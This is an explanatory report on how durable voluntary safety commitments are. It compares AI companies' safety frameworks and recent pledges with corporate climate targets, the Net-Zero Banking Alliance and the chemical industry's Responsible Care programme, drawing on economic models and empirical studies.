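# Do companies drop costly voluntary safety measures? The record of other industries and the durability of AI safety frameworks

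## What counts as a costly voluntary measure, and as dropping one

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, put off training its next model by at least six weeks to work on safety and security, though no law required it to, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Three days later six companies, including Anthropic, agreed with the White House to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Those pledges are also voluntary (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). In July the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, had found that four leading developers had weakened their earlier safety promises (WBUR, 2026, *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds*). Companies in other industries have been making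 and breaking such promises for much longer, so their record can be used for comparison.

### Terms

A voluntary measure is something a company commits to do, or not to do, that no law requires at the time of the commitment. A law may come later. For example, the signatories of the White House accord of September 2026 wrote that it might in time make sense to turn the accord's steps into law, according to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*.

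A costly measure leaves the company with less profit, speed or market share than it would otherwise have. How costly a promise is can therefore depend on the firm making it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the six-week delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company two years ahead of its competitors could accept the same delay and lose almost nothing.

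Some measures belong to a single company. Others are self-regulation, meaning rules that an industry's firms or trade association write and apply to themselves. Either kind can have one of five outcomes.

- *Kept*: the company does what it promised. Anthropic's safety framework called for stricter safeguards, mainly against chemical and biological weapons, once its models became capable enough, and Anthropic (2026) reports that it switched them on in May 2025.
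- *Diluted*: a weaker promise replaces the original. Anthropic's revision of the same framework in February 2026 put public goals in the place of hard commitments.
- *Lapsed*: the company silently stops mentioning the measure. When 2020 arrived, Finnair's financial statements contained nothing about its emissions target for that year, only new targets for 2025 and 2045, as Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) recounts.
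- *Repealed*: the company or industry openly withdraws the measure. American distillers did this in 1996 with their own ban on broadcast advertising.
- *Hollow*: the measure stays formally in force and firms do not act on it. The American chemical industry's safety and environment code, Responsible Care, came close to this in the 1990s. Members graded their own progress, and the trade association had expelled nobody for falling short when King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, examined it.

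These categories can overlap. Anthropic's revision counts as dilution if one looks at the whole framework, but it also removed a pledge to pause development, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anyone who cared mostly about that pledge would call the revision a repeal.

Durability, meaning whether a measure stays in force, is separate from effectiveness, meaning whether it reduces the harm it is supposed to reduce. For example, the chemical industry's Responsible Care code lasted, but King and Lenox found no evidence that members cut their toxic emissions faster than other chemical firms did. The code required firms to have certain practices and staff but let each firm set its own targets, so a company could in principle have satisfied the pollution-prevention part by using less paper in its offices. The industry later added outside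 verification and a system of discipline. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that he thinks these changes helped. A measure can also be effective without being durable, as when a ban does a lot of good for ten years and then ends.

### Why a company would pay for something no law requires

A company may adopt a costly measure out of conviction, though economists tend not to put much weight on that explanation. In *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, Lenox (2003) expects purely altruistic measures to be rare and short-lived, because shareholders remove managers who give away profit, or competitors with lower costs drive their firms out of business. He allows an exception for private companies with a few committed owners. Anthropic moved further from that exception on 19 November 2026, when its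 shares began trading. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes a company trying to hold to its safety values while managing Wall Street's expectations. But the shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay, so there was no obvious sign that investors objected.

The other reasons are financial. The most obvious is fear of regulation, since an industry that appears to police itself may persuade legislators to leave it alone. Campaigners can organise boycotts or bring lawsuits, and protests can delay permits for new sites. A company with a bad reputation may struggle to hire and keep good staff. A firm that followed a recognised code can argue in court that it was not negligent. Insurers may charge more to firms that take fewer precautions. If the promise is part of a contract, the other party can sue if the firm breaks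 it.

Much of this depends on outsiders knowing which companies behave well, and often they don't. When they don't, Lenox writes, activists target the largest and most visible firm, whether or not it is the worst, and the whole industry suffers for the conduct of a few. The standard example is the 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. The share prices of other chemical companies fell as well. In industry polls that King and Lenox cite, only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between one chemical company and the industry as a whole.

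### Why a group of companies finds it harder

If all the firms in an industry share one reputation, each gains when the others behave well. Each is therefore tempted to free ride, enjoying the benefit of the others' restraint without bearing the cost. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large groups need sanctions to overcome free riding, while in a small group one or two members may value the shared good enough to pay more than their share and tolerate the others' free riding. King and Lenox give the example of the chemical company DuPont, which had such a large stake in the industry's reputation that joining Responsible Care made sense for it whatever smaller firms did.

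By Olson's argument, AI should be a fairly easy case, since only a handful of companies build the most advanced models. But those companies are racing each other as well as sharing a reputation, and one that spends money or time on safety gives its competitors a chance to get ahead. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that because rivals can undercut safety spending, voluntary commitments come under steady pressure to erode. An Anthropic executive gave much the same reason for the February revision, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

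Firms that join a scheme can cause two further problems, adverse selection and moral hazard. Adverse selection means that the wrong firms join. A heavy polluter has the most to gain from looking respectable, so it signs up to disguise its record. Moral hazard arises after firms join. If nobody checks, a member can adopt the code on paper, enjoy the protection it gives and skip the work. King and Lenox call the result a "smoke screen," because a common code makes good and bad firms look alike. Their data on Responsible Care fit adverse selection quite well. Large and well-known companies were more likely to join, and so were firms that polluted more than others of their size and sector.

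Other scholars hold that a scheme can work without penalties, because executives dislike being embarrassed in front of their peers, new norms take hold inside firms, and members learn better methods from each other. King and Lenox tested this view against the more pessimistic one and found little support for it in Responsible Care. Lenox reports a later comparison of four trade-association schemes covering chemicals, textiles and paper. Dirtier firms tended to join at least one of them, and cleaner firms tended to join another. The schemes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members. Lenox suggests this history as a likely explanation, and a comparison of four schemes could hardly support a stronger claim.

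Industries are also limited in how hard they can punish their own members. Lobstermen in some New England harbours cut the buoys off the traps of anyone who overfishes, but companies can't do anything like that. Antitrust law restricts collective boycotts and makes fines risky. That leaves expulsion as the main penalty, and a firm that expects to be expelled can leave first.

### A simple decision rule

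These considerations fit into one line. A company keeps a measure as long as

cost ≤ private benefit + (chance of being caught × penalty)

The private benefit is whatever the company itself gains from the measure, such as customers' trust or easier hiring. The expected penalty is what it can expect to lose by breaking its word. In an invented example, the benefit is worth 4 units of money, the chance of being caught is 0.2 and the penalty is 50 units. The expected penalty is then 0.2 × 50 = 10, so the most the company will spend on the measure is 4 + 10 = 14. If the cost rises from 10 to 20, the company drops the measure, even if nobody there has changed their mind about safety.

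The other terms can move as well. The numbers below are again invented.

| What changes | New limit | Kept at a cost of 10? | Kept at a cost of 20? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14 | Yes | No |
| Outside auditors raise the chance of being caught to 0.4 | 24 | Yes | Yes |
| A regulator doubles the penalty to 100 | 24 | Yes | Yes |
| The threat of regulation fades and the benefit falls to 0 | 10 | Only just | No |
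| Outsiders lose interest and the chance of being caught falls to 0.1 | 9 | No | No |

The White House accord addresses several of these terms, but none very firmly. Outside auditors should make a breach easier to detect, but Stan notes that they have no deadline for finishing their work. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that a public promise could allow the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, to punish a company that breaks it. The company would then face a legal penalty rather than only bad publicity, if the agency chose to act. But David Robinson, who had recently resigned from OpenAI's safety team, called the accord "no substitute for hard law" in the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls for the industry* (2026).

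Cost deserves the most attention because more ambitious promises tend to cost more. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) shows why this matters with a model of a trade treaty. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to cut them, and each can punish cheating by raising its tariffs again for a while. The threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a cut of 5 percent. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, since the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Even the threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. The exact figures are specific to this example, but the condition behind them also applies to companies. To deter cheating, the punishment must make the cheat lose at least as much as it gains, regardless of how much the cheating harms everybody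 else. A penalty that looks severe can therefore be too small if breaking the promise is profitable enough.

The rule assumes that a company loses the private benefit when it breaks its promise. In practice, a company that hides the breach keeps the benefit of its good name until someone catches it. With the original numbers, this lowers the limit from 14 to about 11.

The simple rule also leaves out the option of withdrawing openly. Suppose that getting caught cheating costs 50, as before, while an announced withdrawal brings only a week of bad press, which costs 5. If the measure costs 10 and brings a benefit of 4, keeping it leaves the company 6 worse off. Cheating costs 10 on average and withdrawing costs 5, so the company withdraws, though under the simple rule it would have kept the measure. This seems especially relevant to policies that a company writes for itself and can change when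 it likes, because a heavy penalty for breaking a policy does little if the company loses little by changing it.

### Why the record is hard to read

Simply counting how many costly voluntary measures have survived would be misleading, because the count would overstate their durability in some ways and understate it in others.

Famous failures make the record look worse than it is, because newspapers are more likely to cover a company that abandons a promise in a public dispute than one that keeps paying for a routine precaution every year. Quiet lapses make the record look better than it is. Of 1,041 firms with emissions targets ending in 2020, Lu (2025) found that 31 percent had let the target disappear, and the media covered only three of the firms that openly failed.

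Promises that are easy to keep also make the record of compliance look better. Downs and his co-authors illustrate this with a school-board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has hurt the local orchestras. She counts wrong notes at concerts, finds no more than in a district that made no cuts, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She has overlooked that the orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. States similarly avoid signing treaties they expect to break, so a high rate of compliance may show only that they promised little. Companies also choose their own promises, and they do so with no negotiating partner asking for more.

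Some measures have never come under pressure. A promise to stop selling a product if it proves dangerous costs nothing until there is evidence of danger, so twenty years of "compliance" before that point are weak evidence of what the company would do afterwards. For judging AI frameworks, the useful evidence is what companies do when the cost of a measure rises. Research on this is limited. King himself says in Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* that "we don't know enough about how self-regulation is sustained."

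The cases from other industries are therefore ones in which keeping the promise became costly, or plausibly could have. They cover companies' climate targets, the banks' net-zero alliance, Responsible Care, the American nuclear operators' inspection body, and the carmakers' pledge to fit automatic brakes. The others are the factory safety accord in Bangladesh, the distillers' advertising ban, the soy traders' moratorium in the Amazon, and food companies' promises about antibiotics and caged hens. They differ in how they turned out, what a firm stood to lose by breaking its promise, and who was pressing it to comply. They are not a random sample, because all of them left enough records to study, which favours big companies and public disputes. The share that lasted therefore can't be used to estimate how often such measures last in general, but the cases can be used to compare the conditions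 under which companies kept such measures with those under which they dropped them.

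## Company climate targets and the banks' net-zero alliance

Company emissions targets are the nearest thing to a base rate for voluntary promises, because there are many of them and each has a deadline. By the end of 2022, 3,904 companies had set one. In principle, anyone can check after the deadline whether a company met its target. Jiang, Kim and Lu tried to do this for more than a thousand companies with 2020 targets in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (*Nature Climate Change*, January 2025).

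### How many firms met their targets

The data came from CDP (formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project), which sends companies a yearly questionnaire about their emissions and climate plans. The study included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered more than 80 percent of the relevant emissions. It considered emissions from a firm's own operations and from the energy it buys, but not those of suppliers and customers, which firms control less. It also excluded firms that had stopped answering the questionnaire. The remaining 1,041 firms produced about 5 percent of the world's emissions in 2020 from their own operations. On average, their targets called for a cut of about 24 percent.

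A target counted as achieved if the firm reported reaching it, and as failed if the firm was still reporting on it in 2021 and had fallen short. It counted as disappeared if the firm stopped reporting on it before 2021 without having met it. In total, 633 firms achieved their targets, 88 failed and 320 had targets that disappeared. The method probably undercounts lapses slightly, since a firm that met one target and silently dropped another counts as an achiever.

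The success rate depends heavily on how one counts the 320 firms that stopped mentioning their targets. Most of them kept reporting their total emissions to CDP, which made it possible to check whether those with absolute targets (a cut in tonnes, rather than per unit of output) would have met them. The paper found that 63.2 percent would have missed. If the same rate held for all 320, about 202 missed, and adding the 88 open failures brings the total to about 290 out of 1,041.

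| Treatment of the 320 disappeared targets | Firms that missed | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 88 of 721 | 88 percent |
| Assume none missed | 88 of 1,041 | 92 percent |
| Assume 63.2 percent missed | about 290 of 1,041 | 72 percent |
| Count them all as misses | 408 of 1,041 | 61 percent |

The 72 percent figure seems the most realistic, though firms with other kinds of target may have done better or worse than those with absolute targets. The figure based only on reported outcomes is 88 percent.

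The 320 firms whose targets disappeared appear to be a mixture of firms that hid a likely failure and firms that replaced the old target with a more ambitious one for a later year, according to the study. On average, they cut their emissions about as much as the firms that met their targets, but more of them had been behind schedule in earlier years. It is hard to tell from outside which firms were hiding a failure. Finnair's new targets ended in net zero, according to Columbia News Service. They were more ambitious on paper, but they also meant that nobody could judge the airline until five years later.

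The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, because only 15 percent of them happened in 2020. It may have helped some firms meet their targets by shutting down part of their operations. Companies with 2020 targets were larger and had better environmental records than the other firms that report to CDP, so the success rate among companies in general would probably be lower.

### What a missed target cost

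When firms announced these targets, press coverage of their environmental conduct became more favourable, and two large rating agencies raised the firms' environmental scores. Share prices did not move noticeably.

Jiang and colleagues tested whether missing a climate target affected a firm's share price and trading volume in the days around the news, environmental proposals from its shareholders, the tone of its press coverage, or its environmental ratings. They found no significant effect on any of these, except that firms that missed unambitious targets got lower scores from one rating agency, MSCI. They also checked whether investors had already reacted to earlier progress reports, whether observers were forgiving firms for aiming high, and whether the pandemic or the inclusion of low-emission industries was hiding a penalty. None of these explained the result.

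One likely reason is that hardly anybody knew about the failures. All twelve firms that issued press releases about the outcome of their targets had met them. Sustainability reports could be found for 78 of the 88 firms that failed, but only 26 of these acknowledged the failure, 16 of them in plain words such as "missed." The media covered 48 successes, three failures and none of the disappearances.

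The three were FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, and all of them had admitted the failure in their own reports. Around the time of the articles, FedEx's shares fell by about 4 percent and Kraft Heinz's by about 6 percent, relative to what overall market movements would have predicted. Both companies received environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two companies are too few to show that the coverage caused any of this. But if it did, firms that admitted their failure suffered consequences that firms that kept quiet avoided.

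In terms of the decision rule, firms got the private benefit when they announced a target and kept that benefit whatever happened afterwards, while the expected penalty was close to zero. By that reasoning, a company would meet its target only if doing so was cheap or it had its own reasons, such as lower energy bills. At least 61 percent of firms met their targets, so one or the other must have been common. Success rates were highest in health care, finance, real estate and information technology, where cutting emissions tends to be easier. In the energy industry, only two firms openly failed, but about 39 percent had targets that disappeared.

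Firms that set targets in later years tended to have worse environmental records. Jiang and colleagues suggest that these firms may have noticed that nobody was checking whether targets were met, and set their own without much intention of meeting them. This would be a form of adverse selection, even though there was no formal group to join.

Outside attention seems to help. Failures and disappearances were both rarer in countries with a freer press, and firms whose emissions got more media coverage were more likely to meet their targets and less likely to drop them silently. But in countries that require companies to publish environmental information, 34 percent of firms had targets that disappeared, against 22 percent elsewhere. The paper offers two explanations. Firms under more pressure may find it less damaging to silently drop a target than to miss it, or firms elsewhere may report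 success less reliably. The countries differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't settle which explanation is right. If the first is correct, a disclosure law needs to make companies report what happened to each target they set, or it may encourage them to stop mentioning the ones they expect to miss.

### What the banks promised

On 21 April 2021, the United Nations' environment programme announced the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, with 43 founding banks from 23 countries and 28.5 trillion dollars in assets (UNEP, 2021). The banks' promise was mainly about "financed emissions," the emissions of borrowers and other companies in which a bank has money, because most of a bank's effect on the climate comes through the companies it finances. According to UNEP FI's *43 banks launch net zero banking alliance*, members undertook to bring these emissions into line with net-zero emissions by 2050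 and to set targets for 2030 within 18 months of joining.

The alliance's rules were stricter than those behind most company targets. *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) describes them as among the strictest of any climate initiative for banks. Members had to set targets within three years for all or most of nine high-emission sectors, including coal, oil and gas, cement and steel, and have an outside body validate them within four years. They also had to publish their progress. The penalties were much weaker. The alliance could remove a bank that stopped reporting, but it was unclear whether a bank that reported and missed its targets would face any consequences.

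The Net-Zero Banking Alliance had nearly 150 member banks at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). Yildirim and Vanwalleghem (2026) found in *The rise and demise of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance* that founding members' shares fell by about 2 percent when they joined, which suggests that investors took the promise seriously at first and expected it to cost money. The shares of banks that joined later did not change significantly.

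### Whether members lent differently

Sastry and colleagues tracked what the banks did next using a European Central Bank register of nearly all business loans in the euro area. The register covered 331 banking groups, 34 of which had joined the alliance. The members were mostly very large, with average assets of 446 billion euros, compared with about 30 billion for the rest. They also lent a larger share of their money to mining, a category that includes coal, oil and gas. Responsible Care had attracted similar members.

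A member bank's lending to oil companies might fall simply because those companies were borrowing less. To account for this, the study combined three comparisons: lending before and after a bank joined, lending to the sectors it had targeted versus other sectors, and lending by members versus banks that never joined. The strictest version looked at firms that borrowed from both a member and a non-member. If such a firm borrowed less from both, it probably needed less money, but if it borrowed less only from the member, the pledge might be the reason.

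They found no sign that members had moved money away from the sectors they had targeted, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out an effect larger than 2.6 percent. Members did not charge polluting firms more, and they did not increase their funding of renewable power projects faster than other banks.

Banks often say they would rather keep a polluting client and push it to change, so the study also tested whether clients changed. Companies that borrowed from the alliance's members were no more likely to set climate targets, and they did not cut their emissions more, judging by the verified figures that the European Union's carbon market requires. Yet the banks' own environmental ratings rose by 0.77 points on a ten-point scale after they joined.

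*Industrial Composition of Syndicated Loans and Banks' Climate Commitments* (Hale, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a wider group of banks. It covered syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly, from 59 banking groups between 2015 and 2022. Lending shifted away from high-emission industries across the sample, and banks that had signed climate commitments shifted no more than banks that hadn't. Anyone who looked only at the signatories would have mistaken a general trend for an effect of their commitments. The main analysis concerns three other climate initiatives, but there was also no significant effect of net-zero pledges after accounting for lasting differences between banks.

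By contrast, Kacperczyk and Peydró, whose 2022 work Hale and colleagues discuss, found that banks with climate commitments did move lending from high-emission to low-emission firms. Hale and colleagues measured emissions by industry, so they would have missed a bank that switched from a high-emission steelmaker to a cleaner one. The alliance's first targets also ran to 2030, and both studies could observe only the early years, so a bank that planned to make most of its cuts after 2025 would have looked the same as one that planned none. Still, a pledge that has no measurable effect on lending in its first few years is close to hollow, even if the members publish all their targets on time.

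### The exits and the closure

Political pressure in the United States began well before the banks left. In 2022 attorneys-general from 19 Republican-led states opened an investigation into leading American banks, according to Climate Home. Some lawmakers also alleged that membership broke antitrust law. The usual objection is that competitors may not agree to turn customers away. In September 2022, Sastry and colleagues note, several American banks threatened to leave because they feared that stricter United Nations rules on phasing out coal, oil and gas would expose them to legal action, but they stayed for another two years.

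Goldman Sachs left in December 2024, one month after Donald Trump won the presidential election. The rest of the six largest American banks had gone by the end of January, and five leading Canadian banks followed within weeks. The departures of December and January alone took away 22 percent of the alliance's assets, by the count in ABN AMRO's *What does the NZBA exodus tell us about banks’ climate ambitions?*

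The remaining members responded by voting in April 2025 to remove the mandatory targets, as GTR's *Net Zero Banking Alliance backpedals on climate goals* describes. A year earlier, the guidelines had called for 2030 targets consistent with limiting warming to 1.5°C. The new version called only for consistency with the Paris Agreement, which allows anything "well below" 2°C, according to ESG Dive. The alliance's chair told Furness (2025), in *Net Zero Banking Alliance drops 1.5 target*, that the looser rules better reflected the slow pace of change in the real economy. Triodos, a Dutch bank that favours full divestment from fossil fuels, announced its departure on the day of the vote, presumably because it considered the new rules too weak.

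The alliance closed less than a year after it weakened its rules. Between October and the following July, it lost 18 members, according to Trade Treasury Payments' *The domino effect of departures*. On 27 August its steering group opened a vote on whether to stop having members and turn the alliance's guidance into a free-standing framework, UNEP FI (2025) announced. The members agreed on 3 October, and the alliance closed immediately, Insurance Journal (2025) reports. Its guidance on setting targets remained available to any bank.

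The American banks gave no official reason for leaving, so the cause is open to some dispute. Most observers blame politics. Currency's *Banks retreat from climate change commitments*, based on interviews with more than 80 executives from financial institutions, campaign groups and oil and gas companies, argues that the banks needed little pressure to leave because the alliance had never made much business sense. These explanations are compatible. The weak business case can explain why so few banks resisted the political pressure, but it had existed since 2021, so it can't explain why the large American banks all left within a few weeks of an election.

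By late 2024, the main burden of the alliance was membership itself, which was public and made a bank a target for investigations and lawsuits however it lent. Leaving removed much of that risk. This gave banks a reason to leave even though, according to the lending studies, they had barely changed their lending and so had little expense to escape.

Banks also lost little by leaving the alliance. Hartanto et al. studied 102 listed banks and found that the exits had no significant average effect on the share prices of the banks that left. Investors tended to react more favourably to exits by American banks than to exits by others. On several of the exit dates, the shares of banks that had stayed in the alliance fell. Hartanto et al. interpret this as a sign that investors saw staying in a weakening alliance as a liability. If so, each departure gave the remaining members another reason to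 leave.

The 320 companies in Jiang and colleagues' data escaped a penalty because almost nobody was watching them. The banks also escaped one, even though newspapers named each bank that left. A bank that wanted to placate Republican officials had good reason to leave publicly, since a quiet lapse would have left its name on the membership list. Publicity protects a promise only when the people watching want the company to keep it and can hurt the company if it doesn't. The officials with the most power over the banks wanted them to break the promise, much as Brazilian state authorities later wanted soy traders to leave their Amazon moratorium.

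### What happened to the banks' own targets

When banks left the alliance, many at first kept the targets they had set as members. In November 2026 the conservative group Consumers' Research asked the American bank regulator to investigate JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley over climate policies they had kept after leaving, according to Freedom Bunker's *Wall Street’s Climate Cartel Faces New Scrutiny Over “Blatant Weaponization”* (2026), a strongly partisan account.

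Other banks weakened their promises by rewording them. According to e-mc2.gr's *No major banks have yet committed to stop funding new oil, gas*, the TPI Centre, a research group at the London School of Economics, reviewed 36 large banks in 2025 and found that some had replaced "commitment" or "target" with "ambition" or "aspiration." The TPI Centre's *State of the Banking Transition 2026* reported that the banks' overall climate ambition had fallen over three years and that some had cancelled their targets. None of the banks it had followed over that period set a new 2030 target in 2026.

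Two Canadian banks made the biggest public retreats from their climate targets. In 2022, RBC set 2030 targets for the emissions it finances in oil and gas, power generation and cars. It dropped them in April 2026 as "not reasonably achievable" but kept its ambition to reach net zero by 2050. Scotiabank withdrew both its 2030 targets and its 2050 goal, according to The Canadian Press' *RBC, Scotiabank pull back on climate goals* (2026). The banks cited weaker climate policy and rising demand for energy, partly from AI. Scotiabank named the cuts to American clean-energy subsidies, the end of Canada's consumer carbon tax and the lack of progress on carbon capture.

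These reasons are plausible, since a bank can hardly decarbonise its loans if its customers' industries don't change. But RBC dropped the promise that outsiders could have checked in four years and kept the one due in 24. Researchers who study 2030 targets will also find no failure at RBC unless they count withdrawn targets as well as missed ones.

RBC had already dropped its sustainable-finance targets in 2025. It blamed changes to Canada's competition law that affected what it could disclose, according to El Balad's *إعادة هيكلة في أكبر بنوك كندا تطال وظائف المناخ والإستدامة والحوكمة البيئية*. If that was the real reason, RBC's decision resembles the pattern in countries with disclosure laws, where firms were more likely to let a target disappear.

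The retreat has been uneven. Climate Policy Initiative, a research organisation, tracks 1,500 of the world's largest financial institutions, including many that are not banks. Dinheiro Vivo's *As alianças caríam. A evidência fica* reports that in 2025 the share of assets belonging to institutions that the organisation rates as making progress on climate targets fell from 27 to 26 percent, and the share for putting plans into practice fell from 43 to 40 percent. These declines were small for the year in which the main banking alliance collapsed, perhaps partly because the alliance had been adding little.

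European banks scored highest in the TPI Centre's 2026 review. Asianet Newsable's *Major Banks Scale Back Climate Pledges As Global Transition Efforts Show* attributes part of their lead to European Union rules that require them to disclose their financed emissions and their exposure to high-emission sectors. Some of the climate measures that survive in Europe are therefore no longer voluntary.

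## Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Responsible Care has been in force since the late 1980s, far longer than the four and a half years that the banks' climate alliance lasted. The American chemical industry's main trade association still requires its members to take part. Economists have studied whether participating companies pollute less and have fewer accidents, so we can compare how long the programme has lasted with how much effect it has had.

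### How the programme began

Responsible Care was a response to Bhopal and to a later leak at another Union Carbide plant, in Institute, West Virginia. Between 1980 and 1990, favourable public opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent and unfavourable opinion rose from 40 to 58 percent, according to industry figures that King and Lenox cite. People told pollsters that chemical companies had no self-control and did not put safety first. Hardly anybody distinguished between companies, so no firm could repair its reputation alone.

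The Chemical Manufacturers' Association, later renamed the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care in 1988, and its members ratified it in October 1989. The association, founded in 1872 to protect its members from harmful regulation, hoped that better conduct would improve the industry's image and head off stricter laws. Its roughly 180 member firms produced most of the industry's output, and all had to take part to remain members.

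The programme has been influential. It operates in about 60 countries, and after the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico a national commission recommended that offshore drillers set up something similar. At that point there was no empirical evidence that Responsible Care had prevented any accidents, according to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*

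### What members had to do

Members accepted ten guiding principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes covered emergency planning with local communities, pollution, process safety, employees' health, distribution, and dealings with suppliers and customers. They did not specify what results firms had to achieve. Under the pollution code, for example, firms committed to "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", but each firm decided how much to reduce.

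Each firm's chief executive had to sign its yearly self-assessment, and firms could implement the codes at their own pace as long as they reported some progress. The association's policy was to revoke the membership of any firm that persistently ignored the codes, but by 2000 it had never done so. It took what one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist" approach and offered help to slow members instead.

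Members had promised to make their health, safety and environmental policies public. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, an American campaign organisation, tested this by telephoning 192 of their plants with nine questions about those policies. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, report that 58 percent responded and that only 17 percent of those, about 19 plants, answered every question. In 1996 the association introduced a voluntary review, in which people from other chemical firms looked at a member's procedures. When the campaigners repeated their calls in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to give the information.

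These calls are the most direct evidence that part of Responsible Care was hollow, because they tested a specific promise. Emissions data are harder to interpret, because members whose emissions don't fall may have ignored the code or followed it without effect. *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham, 1994) had already pointed to collective-action problems, such as free riding, in the programme.

### Pollution at members' plants

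King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal register where American factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, and compared each plant with others of its size in the same line of business.

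The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half in these years, but most of the acceleration came from firms outside the programme. After 1990 non-members improved about 11 percentage points a year faster than they had before, while the members' pace rose by only about 2 points. This may be because campaigners and neighbours turned their attention to the firms that hadn't joined.

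Members also improved more slowly than similar plants outside the programme, though this result was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms. That test relied on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it is weak evidence either way. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, which would make them look dirtier by comparison. King and Lenox were therefore more confident that the programme had not helped than that it had done harm.

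The main problem with this kind of comparison is that firms chose whether to join. The programme will look worse than it was if firms joined because they found pollution hard to cut and wanted advice, and better if they joined because they were about to cut their pollution anyway. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger) deals with this by looking at each firm's other plants. Suppose Dow Chemical comes under local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway, and if it joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member's plant too. But the pressure in New Jersey has no direct effect on pollution in Louisiana. Differences between firms in the pressure on their other plants therefore make it possible to separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining.

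The published version of the study, from 2013, covered 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. It found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution per unit of output was 15.1 percent higher. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the difference amounts to three to four years of average progress.

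The method assumes that a firm doesn't apply what it learns at one plant to its others, but Dow, for example, might take what it learned in New Jersey to Louisiana. That would make membership's effect on pollution look better than it was, so it can't easily explain why members polluted more. The size of the effect is less certain. An earlier version of the study, with fewer plants, found an increase in pollution in only some of its tests. Neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

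### Accidents at members' plants

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a much more favourable result on accidents. They studied 2,963 plants belonging to 1,867 firms over the same years and found 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital.

Before any adjustment, members had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year, against 1.12 at other plants. But members differed from other firms in many ways, so the study estimated how many accidents they would have had outside the programme. To do this, it used the share of a firm's pollution that consisted of hazardous air pollutants, because this affected whether firms joined but not how safe they were. The law already required firms to reduce these pollutants, so those with a high share could join at little extra cost, and equipment that cleans waste gases does not prevent accidents such as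 tank explosions.

The estimates below are for members' plants, in accidents per 100 plants a year.

| Type of accident | Outside the programme | In the programme | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All serious accidents | 4.31 | 1.32 | −2.99 |
| Accidents involving chemical processes or breaches of related safety rules | 6.70 | 0.95 | −5.75 |
| Fatal accidents | 1.10 | 0.50 | −0.60 (not statistically significant) |

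The first two rows imply reductions of 69 and 86 percent, which are probably too large. Accidents in the second row are a subset of those in the first, yet the model predicts that, outside the programme, the subset would have been more common than the full set. Both estimates are also statistically significant only by a lenient standard. A simpler method, which matched members' plants with similar plants elsewhere, estimated a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year. Even that reduction would prevent losses of about 180 million dollars a year.

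The benefit may not have lasted. Li and colleagues applied a similar method to the years 1995 to 2010 and found no significant difference in accidents between members and other firms. They suggest the programme worked mainly in its early years and for early members, or that the rest of the industry caught up.

### How members could be safer and dirtier

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the two results by the costs and benefits of each improvement. Safety depends heavily on senior managers' attention, and Responsible Care was an inexpensive way to get it. Chief executives had to sign the annual report, plants had to audit themselves, and the heads of leading firms used quarterly regional meetings to pressure those who lagged behind. Workers had an obvious interest in cooperating. A firm with fewer accidents could also expect to pay less for insurance and liability.

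Cutting pollution usually takes capital investment, either to redesign a production process or to treat its waste. The law did not restrict several of the chemicals on the register, so a firm could spend a lot on reducing them and gain nothing.

The decision rule leads to the same conclusion. The expected penalty was close to zero for both parts of the programme, because the association expelled nobody. The cost and the private benefit differed, and members seem to have acted on the part that paid for itself. The comparison is useful because both parts share the same industry, years and programme, which removes many of the differences that complicate comparisons between industries. It holds only if the accident estimate is right at least in direction.

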